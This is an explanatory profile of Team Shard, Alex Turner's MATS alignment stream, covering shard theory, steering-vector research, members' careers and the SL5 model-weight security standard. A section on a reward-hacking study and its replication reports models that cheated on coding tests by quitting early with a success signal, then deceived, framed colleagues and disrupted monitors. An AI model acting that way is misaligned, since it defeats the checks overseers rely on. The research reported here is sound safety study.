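# Team Shard: its members, their work and where they went

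## What Team Shard is and who counts as a member

Team Shard is a group of junior researchers in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems do what people intend. Its members work under Alex Turner, and since 2025 also under Alex Cloud, for a few months at a time in a training programme called MATS. The team is named after shard theory, an account of how trained minds come to want things, which Turner and Quintin Pope developed in 2022.

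MATS, formerly SERI MATS, places people who are new to alignment research with experienced mentors. According to its 2026 homepage, scholars (now called fellows) spend twelve weeks in Berkeley or London with a stipend, housing and money for computing. They can then apply for a funded extension of six to twelve months, and over 80% of applicants get one. Mentors supervise scholars part-time while working elsewhere. The scholars under one mentor, or one pair of mentors, form a stream, and each run of the programme is a numbered cohort. The fifth cohort, in the winter of 2023–24, had 63 scholars and 20 mentors by MATS's count. By 2026 a cohort had about 120 scholars.

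Shard theory starts from the observation that people rarely behave as if they were maximising one fixed goal. Turner, who publishes online as TurnTrout, describes a trained mind as a bundle of learned drives, or "shards", each active in certain situations. For example, a person's habits of caring about a friend called Bill formed mostly while Bill was in the room, so they are strongest when Bill is in sight. This would explain why people tend to care more about those they can see. An AI system that learned its behaviour through training might work the same way. If shard theory is right, a powerful AI system would have many partial goals rather than the single goal that older arguments about AI risk focus on, and it may be enough that the ones favouring human welfare strongly influence what it does.

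In October 2024, Turner still thought shard theory was broadly correct, but wished he had called it the "shard frame" and had stated its claims separately so that others could challenge each one. Nobody has yet formalized it rigorously in mathematical terms, and the stream still advertises for scholars who would like to try.

### The collective of 2022

The name Team Shard is older than Turner's stream. In August 2022 it referred to a loose group of people across the Berkeley alignment community. Formally, the team was part of John Wentworth's MATS stream, where its core members were David Udell, Michael Einhorn and Quintin Pope. The wider group had no clear boundary and included people who put their names to shard theory posts on LessWrong, the web forum where much alignment work first appears.

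The core team wanted to know how the rewards an agent receives in training shape what it ends up valuing. Its first evidence came from an existing experiment in Minecraft. OpenAI had trained an agent that could, at its best, make a diamond pickaxe in four minutes, and Karolis Ramanauskas gave it a full stack of diamonds at the start. An agent that cared only about pickaxes should have started making them as fast as it could, but this one went off to punch trees and craft basic tools, as if it had come to value the usual steps for their own sake. However, its training had also given smaller rewards for those steps, and the agent was clumsy and may simply have been confused.

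The team then trained an agent to play CoinRun, a platform game where the player runs through a level to reach a coin. They planned to move the agent to unfamiliar levels that separated the coin from the things that had accompanied it in training. If the agent would leave its path for one of these things, even if that meant sacrificing another, it must value both to some degree. Shard theory predicted that the agent would value all of them, and an agent that wanted only coins would have come close to refuting the theory. But earlier research had produced CoinRun agents that ran to the right-hand end of the level and ignored the coin. The team conceded that it had not given this enough weight, and switched to text adventures played by language models.

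A smaller part of the team's work was on the internals of a language model. The team replicated some results of ROME, a study of where such models store facts. A model with extra training on sentences about values seemed to store facts about values in the same place as other facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in.

Even clear results from these games would have been weak evidence for shard theory, because most machine-learning researchers already expect a simple agent to follow rough habits. The theory's more surprising claim is that drives learned early survive as a system gets smarter, and a CoinRun agent is probably not smart enough to test that. The team also hypothesized that these drives form predictably, so that someone who knows the training set-up could say beforehand which ones will appear. Researchers can test this in small systems, though the work of 2022 had only begun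 to do so.

### Turner's stream and its cohorts

Turner became a MATS mentor in the winter of 2023. He had just switched from theory to experiments because AI was moving fast and he wanted to have a concrete effect on it. He was also tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and Andrew Critch, another alignment researcher, had persuaded him that such arguments achieve little. As Turner remembers it, Critch advised him to "go and do something they don't know how to do" and let people ask how. Steering vectors, the technique that made the team known, date from that winter.

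The table gives the cohorts from then until the summer of 2025, with the main work that Turner and Cloud credit to the team.

| Cohort | Season | Work |
|---|---|---|
| MATS 3.0 | Winter 2023 | Steering the language model GPT-2-XL |
| MATS 4.0 | Summer 2023 | Steering Llama 2, by a scholar from another stream |
| MATS 5.0 | Winter 2024 | Finding hidden behaviours in language models without labelled examples |
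| MATS 6.0 | Summer 2024 | Gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data |
| MATS 7.0 | Winter 2025 | Removing a capability from a model so that light retraining does not restore it |
| MATS 8.0 | Summer 2025 | How training can make a model's written reasoning misleading; ways to limit the exploiting of badly specified tasks |

MATS 9.0 ran from January to March 2026 and MATS 10.0 from June to August. The programme then added an autumn cohort, making three cohorts a year. MATS scheduled the first autumn cohort for ten weeks, from September 28 to December 4, 2026.

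### Scholars, collaborators and co-mentors

Lists of Team Shard's "members" tend to mix several groups. The clear cases are scholars who were in Turner's stream in a numbered MATS cohort. Turner and Cloud give cohort numbers for several of them, such as Lisa Thiergart (MATS 3.0) and Jacob Goldman-Wetzler (MATS 6.0).

Collaborators are harder to classify because they wrote papers with the team but haven't been shown to have been scholars in it. Nina Panickssery is the best example. Turner and Cloud count the paper she published on steering Llama 2 among the stream's research outputs, but MATS records her as a scholar of Evan Hubinger, a mentor at Anthropic. Treating co-authorship as membership would credit Turner's stream with another mentor's scholar and her later career.

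Cloud was a scholar in MATS 6.0 and has been a co-mentor since the start of MATS 7.0, so he appears both as a mentor and among the former mentees whose jobs the stream advertises. The core team of 2022 is a separate case because it was formally part of Wentworth's stream and Turner was not yet a MATS mentor.

A cohort number is therefore the safest test of membership, at least from 2023 onwards. A coloured Team Shard shirt is a less formal test, because only people who have joined the team can get one. The team sells its other shirts to anybody at close to cost.

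### How the stream works

Turner and Cloud promote the stream to applicants by emphasising how much time they give scholars. Their recruiting post for summer 2026 (Turner and Cloud, in *Team Shard*) offers each scholar a weekly meeting of about 45 minutes with each mentor, plus a weekly team lunch. The version on Turner's site promises the 45 minutes with Turner but only "sporadic" meetings with Cloud. The programme's page for the stream, MATS's *Team Shard*, advertises more than two hours of one-to-one meetings a week, more than either of the other descriptions. The amount may have changed between cohorts. All three figures are well above the half-hour call with a remote mentor that Turner and Cloud describe as the alternative.

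The winter 2026 cohort held its main weekly meetings on Thursday mornings. Each project had a little under an hour to present the past week's experiments, discuss the results and plan the next ones. Lunch and other team activities followed. A scholar from that cohort valued the precise criticism, but also remembered feeling deflated on learning that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. Both mentors pressed people to move faster and try more ambitious things.

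The same scholar spent about five of the twelve weeks looking for a project, running small experiments to see which ideas might fail early. Other streams, as far as this scholar could tell, allowed two weeks at most. This is one person's experience of one cohort, but it fits the stream's stated preference for developing new methods over building on old ones. The long search leaves only about seven weeks for the project, so the extension probably matters more here than in a stream that assigns projects on the first day.

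Outside research, scholars lifted weights with Turner every Wednesday and Thursday in the summer of 2025 and went hiking together in early 2026.

### Turner's own employment

Descriptions of Turner's job conflict. TurnTrout's research page lists him on Google DeepMind's scalable alignment team "as of November 2023" and describes a project he did there between November 2024 and September 2025. Scholars in the winter of 2026 also knew him as a Google DeepMind researcher. But MATS lists him as independent and gives no start date.

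Turner left Google DeepMind on June 9, 2026, according to the biographical note under his Transformer essay *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. So he was probably there for all but the last of the cohorts from 2023 to the summer of 2026, though his employment in the earliest months is unconfirmed. He resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which by his account set no binding limits on the use of its AI for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. He had sent Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, a 25-page proposal for stricter terms, but senior policy staff never gave him an answer.

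In the essay, Turner describes himself as unemployed and says he has joined no other AI company. He published a longer account, *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, on July 15, 2026. The MATS listing does not indicate a new employer.

### Where MATS alumni go

Several former members of Team Shard now work in AI safety, as do most MATS alumni. According to MATS's homepage, the programme has trained over 527 researchers since late 2021, and 80% of alumni work in alignment, transparency or security. A 2026 MATS announcement gives the same 80% but only for people who finished before 2025, and adds that 10% have co-founded AI safety startups. The narrower wording is better because someone who finished a few months ago may still be on an extension or looking for work, and a good share of Team Shard's scholars are recent.

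"Working in safety" also covers more than holding a job. In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four cohorts and got 72 replies, a 46% response rate. Of those who replied, 49% had a job or internship in alignment or AI control, a related field. Another 29% were doing independent alignment research, which can mean anything from a well-funded project to a gap between jobs. Only one person (1.4%) reported working on AI capabilities, which means making systems more powerful. MATS later heard from two more people in the same cohorts who were doing so, and including them would raise the share to 4.1%. More recent career data for the programme show about one alumnus in a capabilities role for every eight in safety, so the survey probably understated how many alumni take that path.

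These figures are of little use for judging what MATS itself contributes. About 2,200 people applied for the summer of 2026 and about 120 received offers, and many people selected this way would presumably have found work in the field anyway. The same caution applies to Team Shard, whose mentors choose from a strong pool of applicants.

Figures for single cohorts would make a closer comparison, and there is one attempt at them, based on a survey that MATS sent out in the third quarter of 2025. That analysis is at best a starting point for further checking, because the 123 respondents chose to take part, lean towards the engaged and successful according to the analysis itself, and number only 4 to 20 per cohort in its table. The results are also inconsistent. In the table, between 83% and 100% of each cohort work at AI safety organisations, while the written summary gives a range of 50% to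 "80%+". For the most recent group, 18 people, the table has 94% at safety organisations and 100% at frontier labs, so either the two categories overlap almost completely or someone coded the answers wrongly.

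## What the 2023 group did: the maze network and steering GPT-2-XL

In the winter of 2023, Turner's first cohort studied a small network that solves mazes and found that they could change where it went by editing its activations, without retraining it. They soon tried the same idea on a language model, GPT-2-XL.

### The maze network

The group chose one of 15 maze networks that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to study how an AI system can learn a different goal from the one its designers meant. Each network controls a simulated mouse that earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The chosen network has 3.5 million parameters. During its training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five block at the top right of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the top-right corner instead.

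In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) first checked whether they could predict that choice. They took about 5,000 mazes in which the mouse comes to a fork, with the cheese one way and the corner the other. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often. A simple statistical model that used three distances was right 82.4% of the time.

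One of these was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. If an agent is only trying to reach its reward quickly, walking distance should affect its choice but straight-line distance should not. Shard theory predicts that straight-line distance will matter too, because nearby cheese should trigger a learned drive. Turner had proposed this test before the project began, according to the group's first write-up, the LessWrong post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023). The prediction came true, but the effect is small. Removing straight-line distance from the statistical model lowers its accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 81.7%. For 4 of the 13 networks that the group compared, this distance had no weight in the statistical model or a weight in the wrong direction.

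The group then looked at the activations about halfway through the network. There are 32,768 of them, arranged in 128 grids, or channels, and each grid works as a coarse map of the maze. Grietzer noticed that channel 55 had positive values wherever the cheese was. The group found eleven channels like this by eye.

To test them, the group replaced the values in these channels with values from a different maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, values from a maze with cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, the swap changed the mouse's most likely move at the fork in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place, and in 11% when it was in the same place. So the channels track the cheese but also carry other information.

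Turner suspected that moving the positive values would move the mouse. The group set a single activation in channel 55 to +5.5, at the grid point that matched a chosen spot in the maze, and the mouse often went to that spot. To measure the effect, they took the geometric mean of the network's probabilities for the correct steps along the shortest path to each target. On 13-by-13 mazes the average was 0.647 with one channel edited and 0.695 with all eleven. These figures are per-step averages, not success rates. A mouse with a 0.647 chance of the right move at every step would walk a ten-step path without a mistake only about 1% of the time, although it might still reach the target eventually.

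Retargeting worked best for spots near the route from the mouse's starting point at the bottom left to the top-right corner. It got worse farther from that route and in larger mazes. Putting real cheese at the target worked better than any of the edits, so the network has other ways of tracking cheese that the group did not find.

A reader of the LessWrong post questioned whether channel 55 was related to motivation, since it might only encode the cheese's location. The reply was that "motivation" must at some point reduce to simple computations, and that changing the encoded location counts as redirecting the agent. That definition is reasonable, but it makes the result weaker evidence about goals than "retargeting the agent" suggests.

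### The cheese and top-right vectors

The cheese vector was the first edit the group tried. They ran the network twice on the same maze, once with cheese and once without, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. When they subtracted the resulting list of 32,768 numbers from the network's activations at every later step, the mouse mostly ignored the cheese and went towards the corner. Random numbers of a similar size made the mouse's behaviour incoherent, so the effect did not come from disturbance alone.

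Adding the cheese vector, however, did almost nothing. Grietzer's explanation was that subtracting the vector removes the network's information about cheese at one location, while adding it supplies information the network already has when cheese is there. This would also explain why a vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. The explanation is incomplete, because in a few mazes the network with the vector subtracted behaved differently from a network run with no cheese in the maze.

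The group made a second vector from a pair of mazes, one of which had a path reaching farther into the top-right corner. Adding this vector drew the mouse to the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the mouse away. Subtracting the cheese vector while adding the top-right vector produced both effects, which surprised Mini and colleagues because nobody had trained the network to handle such additions.

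These results raised the question of whether a similar method would work in language models. Turner initially recorded a 60% chance that it could quickly change a language model's values. He lowered his estimate to 35% in early March 2023, after a few other vectors had failed in the maze, and raised it to 65% five days later.

### Activation addition in GPT-2-XL

GPT-2-XL is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2019. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a list of 1,600 numbers for each token through 48 layers. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, changed these numbers partway through. Their method, activation addition, takes two contrasting prompts such as "Love" and "Hate", runs the model on each, and records the activations at one layer. The difference between the two,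 multiplied by a chosen strength, is the steering vector. When a user's prompt reaches the same layer, the method adds the vector to its activations and lets the model carry on as usual:

new activations = old activations + strength × ("Love" activations − "Hate" activations)

The table shows this for one token of the prompt "I hate you because", with two numbers per token instead of 1,600. All the numbers are invented. In this example, the first number in each pair tracks how affectionate the text is.

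| Step | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Activations for "Love" | 3 | 1 |
| Activations for "Hate" | −1 | 2 |
| "Love" minus "Hate" | 4 | −1 |
| Multiplied by a strength of 5 | 20 | −5 |
| User's prompt before steering | −6 | 8 |
| User's prompt after steering | 14 | 3 |

The later layers receive 14 and 3 instead of −6 and 8, and they continue the sentence as if it were affectionate. In the real model, the group added this vector before layer 6 at a strength of 5. GPT-2-XL normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult. With the vector, one continuation was "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever."

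Nishant Subramani and colleagues had already used the term "steering vector" in 2022 for vectors they found by optimisation, and Kenneth Li and colleagues independently developed a method close to activation addition. The 2023 group added a way to get a usable vector from as few as two prompts, without training.

The examples in the paper are each the best of three attempts, so the measured tests are better evidence. Adding a wedding vector at the best layer raised the share of GPT-2-XL's continuations that contained wedding-related words from about 2% to over 90%. Vectors for other topics, except "art", raised the share of on-topic text by 5 to 20 percentage points. The wedding vector also made the model better at predicting real sentences about weddings and had almost no effect on its predictions for other sentences or on its factual knowledge.

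The group compared the vector with putting the word "weddings" in front of the text. The extra word improved the model's predictions about as much on wedding sentences but made them noticeably worse on unrelated ones. This is good evidence that a vector does something different from an extra word. It is weak evidence on whether steering beats prompting, because nobody trying to get text about weddings would write a prompt like that.

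Later versions of the paper added tests on newer models. On a standard toxicity test, steering slightly lowered the scores of Meta's OPT model, from 0.134 to 0.112, and Llama 3, from 0.114 to 0.108. In another test, models had to continue negative film reviews in a positive tone. Steering raised Llama 3's success rate from 41.7% to 66.9%, which the paper counts as a state-of-the-art result. But the closest rival method, PREADD, was tested only on the older OPT, where it scored 62.4% to activation addition's 56.4%. PREADD's text was about three times worse on the paper's measure of fluency, so the real advantage of activation addition was more readable output.

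Some vectors failed. Adding "Love" without subtracting "Hate" left the insults in place, and a wedding vector at a strength of 100 produced gibberish. The group also tried to make the model follow any use of the word "goose" with a scream, but got nonsense. Users have to choose the layer and the strength themselves, and they need access to the model's internals, which companies that sell access to their models generally do not give.

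### Who did what

Both papers list contributions, and the LessWrong post gives the roles that Turner, Mini, Grietzer, MacDiarmid and Udell had at the time. Turner proposed and supervised the maze project, suggested the cheese vector, and came up with activation addition. The table covers the other authors. It lists Thiergart as a scholar because Turner and Cloud place her in the same cohort, and Sharma, Meek, Leech and Vazquez as collaborators because neither paper describes them as scholars in the stream.

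| Person | Maze project | GPT-2-XL project | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ulisse Mini | Maze editor, plots of the mouse's choices, code | Infrastructure, experiments on other models | Scholar |
| Peli Grietzer | Statistics, discovery of channel 55 | Not an author; independently checked the text-generation settings | Scholar |
| Lisa Thiergart | Not an author; helped organise the project | Experiments on where in a prompt to add the vector, theory | Scholar |
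| Monte MacDiarmid | Code infrastructure, advice | Most of the main code library | Collaborator |
| David Udell | Helped write the LessWrong post | Wrote and edited the original post, produced examples | Collaborator |
| Mrinank Sharma | Wrote or drafted most of the paper | None | Collaborator |
| Austin Meek | Extra analyses, figures, help with writing | None | Collaborator |
| Gavin Leech | None | New experiments, formal description of the method, main text of the paper | Collaborator |
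| Juan J. Vazquez | None | Toxicity and sentiment tests, part of the text | Collaborator |

Mini, Grietzer, Sharma and Meek share equal credit on the maze paper, but only Mini and Grietzer had MATS funding. Udell's status is the least clear, because he was in the core team in 2022 but the LessWrong post describes him as an independent researcher, as it does MacDiarmid.

Much of the work on the GPT-2-XL paper came after the original post. Turner credited Leech, who was not in the stream, as the technical writer and Thiergart with helping to manage the project. Leech's website lists 190 hours of work on the paper under an earlier title, *Steering Language Models Without Optimisation*.

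### Nina Panickssery and the Llama 2 paper

Panickssery was Hubinger's scholar and collaborated with Turner. In a post she wrote during the programme, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, she names Hubinger as her mentor and thanks Turner for feedback and ideas. Turner is the last of the paper's six authors. The conference version, Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), lists her under her former surname. According to her MATS alumni page, *Nina Panickssery*, it won an Outstanding Paper Award at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

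In activation addition, a vector from a single pair of prompts is noisy. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) fixed this weakness in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*. They gave the model hundreds of multiple-choice questions twice each, once with the answer that showed a certain behaviour and once with the opposite answer. They then averaged the differences in activations and added the result at every token after the user's prompt.

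They tried this on seven behaviours, with 50 new questions for each. In the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the average probability of choosing the answer that accepted human correction was 0.57. It rose to 0.83 with the vector added and fell to 0.45 with it subtracted. Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, was an exception. Its score fell from 0.63 in both cases, to 0.60 and 0.56.

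The paper describes the harm to the model's general abilities as minimal. The test was a set of two-option knowledge questions, on which guessing would score 0.5. The unsteered model scored 0.63, and the steered versions scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Most of the changes were small, but the largest drop removed nearly half of the model's advantage over guessing.

### What later work found

Turner later joined Mark Kurzeja at Google DeepMind in trying to use steering to make a commercial model, Gemini 1.5, more factual. Panickssery's method did not seem to work on that model, so they trained their vectors instead. On the first version of Gemini 1.5, the trained vectors raised scores by more than 10% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions.

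Steering's gains over simpler methods disappeared when Google updated the model. Steering had looked good partly because the first version made poor use of examples in its prompt. The new version learned from them much better. With 256 examples it scored 95% on TruthfulQA, compared with 92.6% with a steering vector. An apparent improvement on a second test turned out to come from reversed answer labels. Turner and Kurzeja also came to doubt that the multiple-choice form of TruthfulQA measures truthfulness. They called the result "largely negative" and ended the project.

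On AxBench, a large benchmark for controlling language models, the simpler methods of prompting and further training have also consistently done better than editing activations. Reliability is another problem. *Steering off Course*, by Queiroz Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, tested three steering methods on up to 36 models with between 1.5 billion and 70 billion parameters, and the results varied substantially. The original studies of those methods had used only a handful of models. Activation addition was not one of the three, but the early evidence for it also came from a handful of models, so its results may not carry over to others either.

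## Where the members of 2022 and 2023 went

Lisa Thiergart moved from research on steering vectors to AI policy in 2023. She now runs an organisation that designs datacentres meant to withstand foreign intelligence services. Her career after MATS is better documented in public sources than that of anyone else in the early groups.

### Lisa Thiergart at MIRI

Thiergart did eight months of alignment research at MATS before the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hired her as research manager in summer 2023. MIRI is a non-profit that has long warned about the dangers of smarter-than-human AI. It was reorganising at the time and announced that she would manage its research staff, work out a new research strategy and help new teams grow.

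In February 2024 she founded one such team, on technical governance, which does the technical work that AI regulation and treaties would depend on. The team studies ways to verify compliance, such as how countries that had agreed to limit the training of powerful AI systems could check on one another. It also studies what tests of AI models fail to reveal.

MIRI now lists Thiergart as the team's former research lead. David Abecassis, one of its researchers, had been her scholar at MATS, where he studied competition between the United States and China. Before that he was the lead designer of the video game Teamfight Tactics.

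Thiergart spent two years at MIRI, according to *Lisa Thiergart*, her staff biography at the Institute for Security and Technology (IST). IST, her next employer, is an American think tank that works on technology and national security. She became senior director of its SL5 Task Force, which began in March 2025, and led it with IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner.

### The SL5 work

Security Level 5, or SL5, is the highest of five levels that the RAND Corporation proposed in 2024 for protecting an AI model's weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model and strip out its safety training. The levels range from keeping out amateurs at Level 1 to withstanding top-priority operations by the most capable states at Level 5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares such an operation to 1,000 experts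 working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion.

No organisation has reached SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *2025 Annual Report*, and RAND did not think it possible with existing tools. Thiergart (2025), in her May talk *Security*, put most leading AI companies between levels 2 and 3. This was her own estimate, since companies don't publish theirs.

The task force wants companies to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to switch to SL5 within months of deciding to, but does not expect them to work at that level straight away. The standard allows six months for the switch, the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six, and Thiergart's IST biography gives one to three. The first version of the standard, dated March 2026, concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as secure buildings and chips with better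 built-in protection.

Under the standard, a company would develop its most sensitive models on a network with no connection to the outside world. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" within that network. Each enclave would occupy a single site and run only code that the company had tested and signed. The connection out of an enclave would be physically too slow for an intruder to copy the weights out, even after beating every other defence. As a hypothetical example, a one-terabyte file would take more than three years to leave through a connection limited to 10 kilobytes a second.

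Even the company's own engineers could move large amounts of data between enclaves only by carrying it on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several sites. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question. They also don't know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help, or whether anyone can reliably detect data that an attacker has planted to corrupt a model. Vetting is particularly difficult because, as Thiergart pointed out in her talk, many technical staff at American AI companies are not US citizens and official security clearances take too long.

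Thiergart also argued in 2025 that companies should treat their own AI models as possible insider threats. She did not believe any security measures could contain a superintelligent system indefinitely, but thought they could give researchers more time to work on alignment. The first version of the standard includes nothing designed specifically for misaligned models, though many of its defences against spies would also help against such models.

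Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the standard as individuals, which does not commit their employers. Outside the task force, *AI Integrity* (2026), a policy paper on hidden backdoors in AI models, cites the work as one of several steps towards a common framework. It recommends that NIST, the US standards agency, develop voluntary standards with SL5 as the top tier. This is a sign of interest among specialists, but getting a company to pay for such a datacentre and accept the slower work will be harder.

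By November 2026 Thiergart was chief executive of Security Level 5, a separate organisation that she founded, according to MATS's *Lisa Thiergart*. She probably left IST during 2026, since the Foresight Institute's *Lisa Thiergart*, a page about a 2026 grant, still gives her title there. Two of her IST colleagues, Luis Cosio and a researcher who goes by Guy, now mentor alongside her at MATS under the SL5 name. IST says it "incubated" the SL5 Task Force, so the new organisation looks like a spin-off. It plans to build a prototype datacentre with leading AI companies, and MATS's *Lisa Thiergart, Luis Cosio, Guy (SL5 Task Force)* invites scholars to test the datacentre's physical security.

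### Monte MacDiarmid and the reward-hacking study

Monte MacDiarmid, the collaborator who wrote most of the code library for the GPT-2-XL project, later did research at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) lists him as first author and Alex Cloud as a co-author. MacDiarmid's role since then is unconfirmed.

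The paper is about what else a model learns when it learns to cheat. A model in training might have to write a program that passes a set of tests. It can make the program quit early with a signal that means "success" instead of solving the problem. This is called reward hacking, and it earns the full reward if nobody has closed the loophole.

MacDiarmid and colleagues taught models about such tricks either by describing the tricks in the prompt or by first training the models on invented documents, such as blog posts and news articles, that explained them. They then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's real training process, where the tricks worked. Models that learned to cheat on these tasks also behaved badly in tests unrelated to coding. Their behaviour included deception and sabotage, as The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and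 lie* reported, although nobody had trained them to do either.

Strictly forbidding the tricks made things worse. The paper's remedy, which researchers call inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that hacking is acceptable. The reasoning is that a model rewarded for cheating against instructions may go on to disobey in other situations, while a model that has permission learns only the trick. This doesn't stop the hacking itself, so developers would still have to fix the loopholes.

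Outsiders could not check these results directly because Anthropic's models and training tasks are private, so Golechha, Black and Bloom rebuilt the experiment with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026). They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS, with about 70,000 invented documents.

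All four models learned to cheat when the prompt described the tricks, even though it also said not to use them. When the models knew of the tricks only from documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. The table shows the four Olmo runs in which the knowledge came from documents. The average covers six tests, including whether the model frames a colleague and whether it disrupts a system that monitors it.

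| Model and run | Average misbehaviour | Framing a colleague | Disrupting a monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, first run | 12.8% | 65% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B, second run | 10.0% | 39% | 10% |
| Olmo 32B, first run | 6.3% | 25% | 9% |
| Olmo 32B, second run | 5.7% | 15% | 15% |

In the first run, the framing test alone accounts for more than four-fifths of the average. A model that frames colleagues 65% of the time but scores low on everything else has a serious fault, which is different from having become generally malicious.

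Golechha and colleagues also trained control models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The larger Olmo model behaved clearly worse than its control. The comparison was less certain for the smaller model, because its control had also drifted towards misbehaviour.

In two of the four models, the invented documents raised misbehaviour before training on the coding tasks began, an effect MacDiarmid and colleagues had not seen. So in at least some open models, part of the harm may come from training on documents about cheating rather than from practice at cheating.

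The replication also included six runs of inoculation prompting on the smaller Olmo model, each with a different wording. The model learned to cheat in all six, and soonest when the prompt asked it to. Misbehaviour on the framing and monitoring tests was highest with inoculation prompts, which are meant to reduce it. This is weak evidence against the remedy, because each wording had only one run on a small model, and a training setting probably held misbehaviour down overall.

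The percentages are also hard to compare with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that the original graders, which worked for Claude, sometimes scored gibberish or confusion from smaller models as bad intent, so they used a stricter grader that counted only clear cases of malice or deception. Their results support the claim that learning to cheat can make a model worse in other ways, but how much worse seems to depend heavily on the model and the test.

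### Peli Grietzer

Peli Grietzer, who discovered the cheese-tracking channel in the maze network, has a doctorate in comparative literature from Harvard and writes about machine learning, philosophy and literature. In July 2025 Grietzer was turning his academic work, a philosophy of literature that draws on mathematics, into a book for general readers.

By February 2026 he had also published a long essay on alignment, *After Orthogonality*, in The Gradient. It starts from the claim that rational people do not have final goals and that rational AI systems shouldn't either. In its account, people take part in "practices", such as mathematics or friendship, and judge their actions by the standards of the practice.

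Grietzer's main example is mathematics. A good mathematician tries to do excellent mathematics rather than maximise the number of theorems in the world, and part of what makes mathematics excellent is that it tends to lead to more. His formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". In morality, this means that someone who cares about honesty promotes it honestly. An AI system with honesty as its goal might lie today if that would produce more honesty later, but one that practised honesty in Grietzer's sense would have no reason to.

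The idea resembles shard theory, which also rejects the picture of a mind with one fixed goal. The argument depends on whether this way of acting is "natural", by which Grietzer means, among other things, stable and easy for a neural network to learn. A reader of the Substack version, Grietzer's *The Reasonable Effectiveness of Virtue*, liked the formula but was not persuaded that it is natural, and that is the right claim to question. People may well reason like this because of how they grow up and live together, and it would take experiments to find out whether training gives an AI system the same habits. A further problem, which Grietzer acknowledges, is that an AI system devoted to helping one person's practice could harm other people's.

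### Quintin Pope and the others from 2022

Quintin Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University in June 2023, when Daniel Filan interviewed him for the podcast AXRP. His university research applied language-processing methods to biological data. In the interview, he mostly defended shard theory's interest in how people develop values.

Pope compared giving AI systems human values to copying a painting. A photograph reproduces the colours more exactly than a second painter could, but it misses the texture of the brushstrokes. The second painter captures some of that texture without thinking about it, because the copy is made in the same way as the original. Nobody has a full list of what people value, so Pope thought it safer to give AI systems values through a process like the one by which people form theirs than to specify the values directly. This assumes that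 human learning and the training of neural networks are alike in the ways that matter, and Pope was fairly confident that they are.

He was also much less worried than many people in the field. An undated Oregon State University profile, *The conscience of AI*, describes him as a doctoral student and gives his estimate of the chance of "pure AI doom" as less than 1%. MIRI, by contrast, called the world's situation "generally very dire" when it announced Thiergart's hiring. Pope's later employment is unconfirmed.

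David Udell kept working on the internals of language models after the steering project. His LessWrong posts from September 2023 onwards are mostly about interpretability, the study of how a network produces its outputs. As of October 2025, his latest post was from July 22 of that year. Its title begins with "(Not) Explaining", and it describes an attempt to explain how GPT-2-Small, a smaller version of the model the team had steered, processes text.

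The last dated record of Ulisse Mini is a LessWrong question from January 19, 2024, about common failures of rationality. As of June 2026, Mini had not posted there since. Forum posts are a poor guide to a career, because many researchers stop posting when they take a job. Michael Einhorn was on the core team in August 2022, and his later work is unconfirmed.

### Mrinank Sharma and the other collaborators

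Mrinank Sharma, a collaborator who drafted most of the maze paper, later led Anthropic's safeguards research team. He worked there on sycophancy and the risk that AI could help people make biological weapons. One of his last projects was about how AI assistants might "make us less human", NDTV (2026) reported.

Sharma resigned on February 9, 2026 and posted his letter to colleagues on X the same day. He wanted work that fitted his values better, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Sharma Steps Down Over Values and Risk* (2026). In the letter he wrote that he had seen, in himself and at Anthropic, how "we constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". Business Today's *Anthropic's head of AI safety Mrinank Sharma resigns* (2026) quotes his warning that human wisdom would have to grow as fast as technical power.

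Anthropic had released a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, a few days earlier, and people online speculated that the company had compromised on safety to release it quickly. Sharma's reported reasons for leaving are more general. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Safeguards Lead Resigns, Warning ‘The World Is in Peril’*, he planned to move back to the UK, write, and take a degree in poetry.

The later jobs of three other collaborators, Austin Meek, Gavin Leech and Nina Panickssery, are unconfirmed.

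## The scholars of 2024 to 2026 and their later posts

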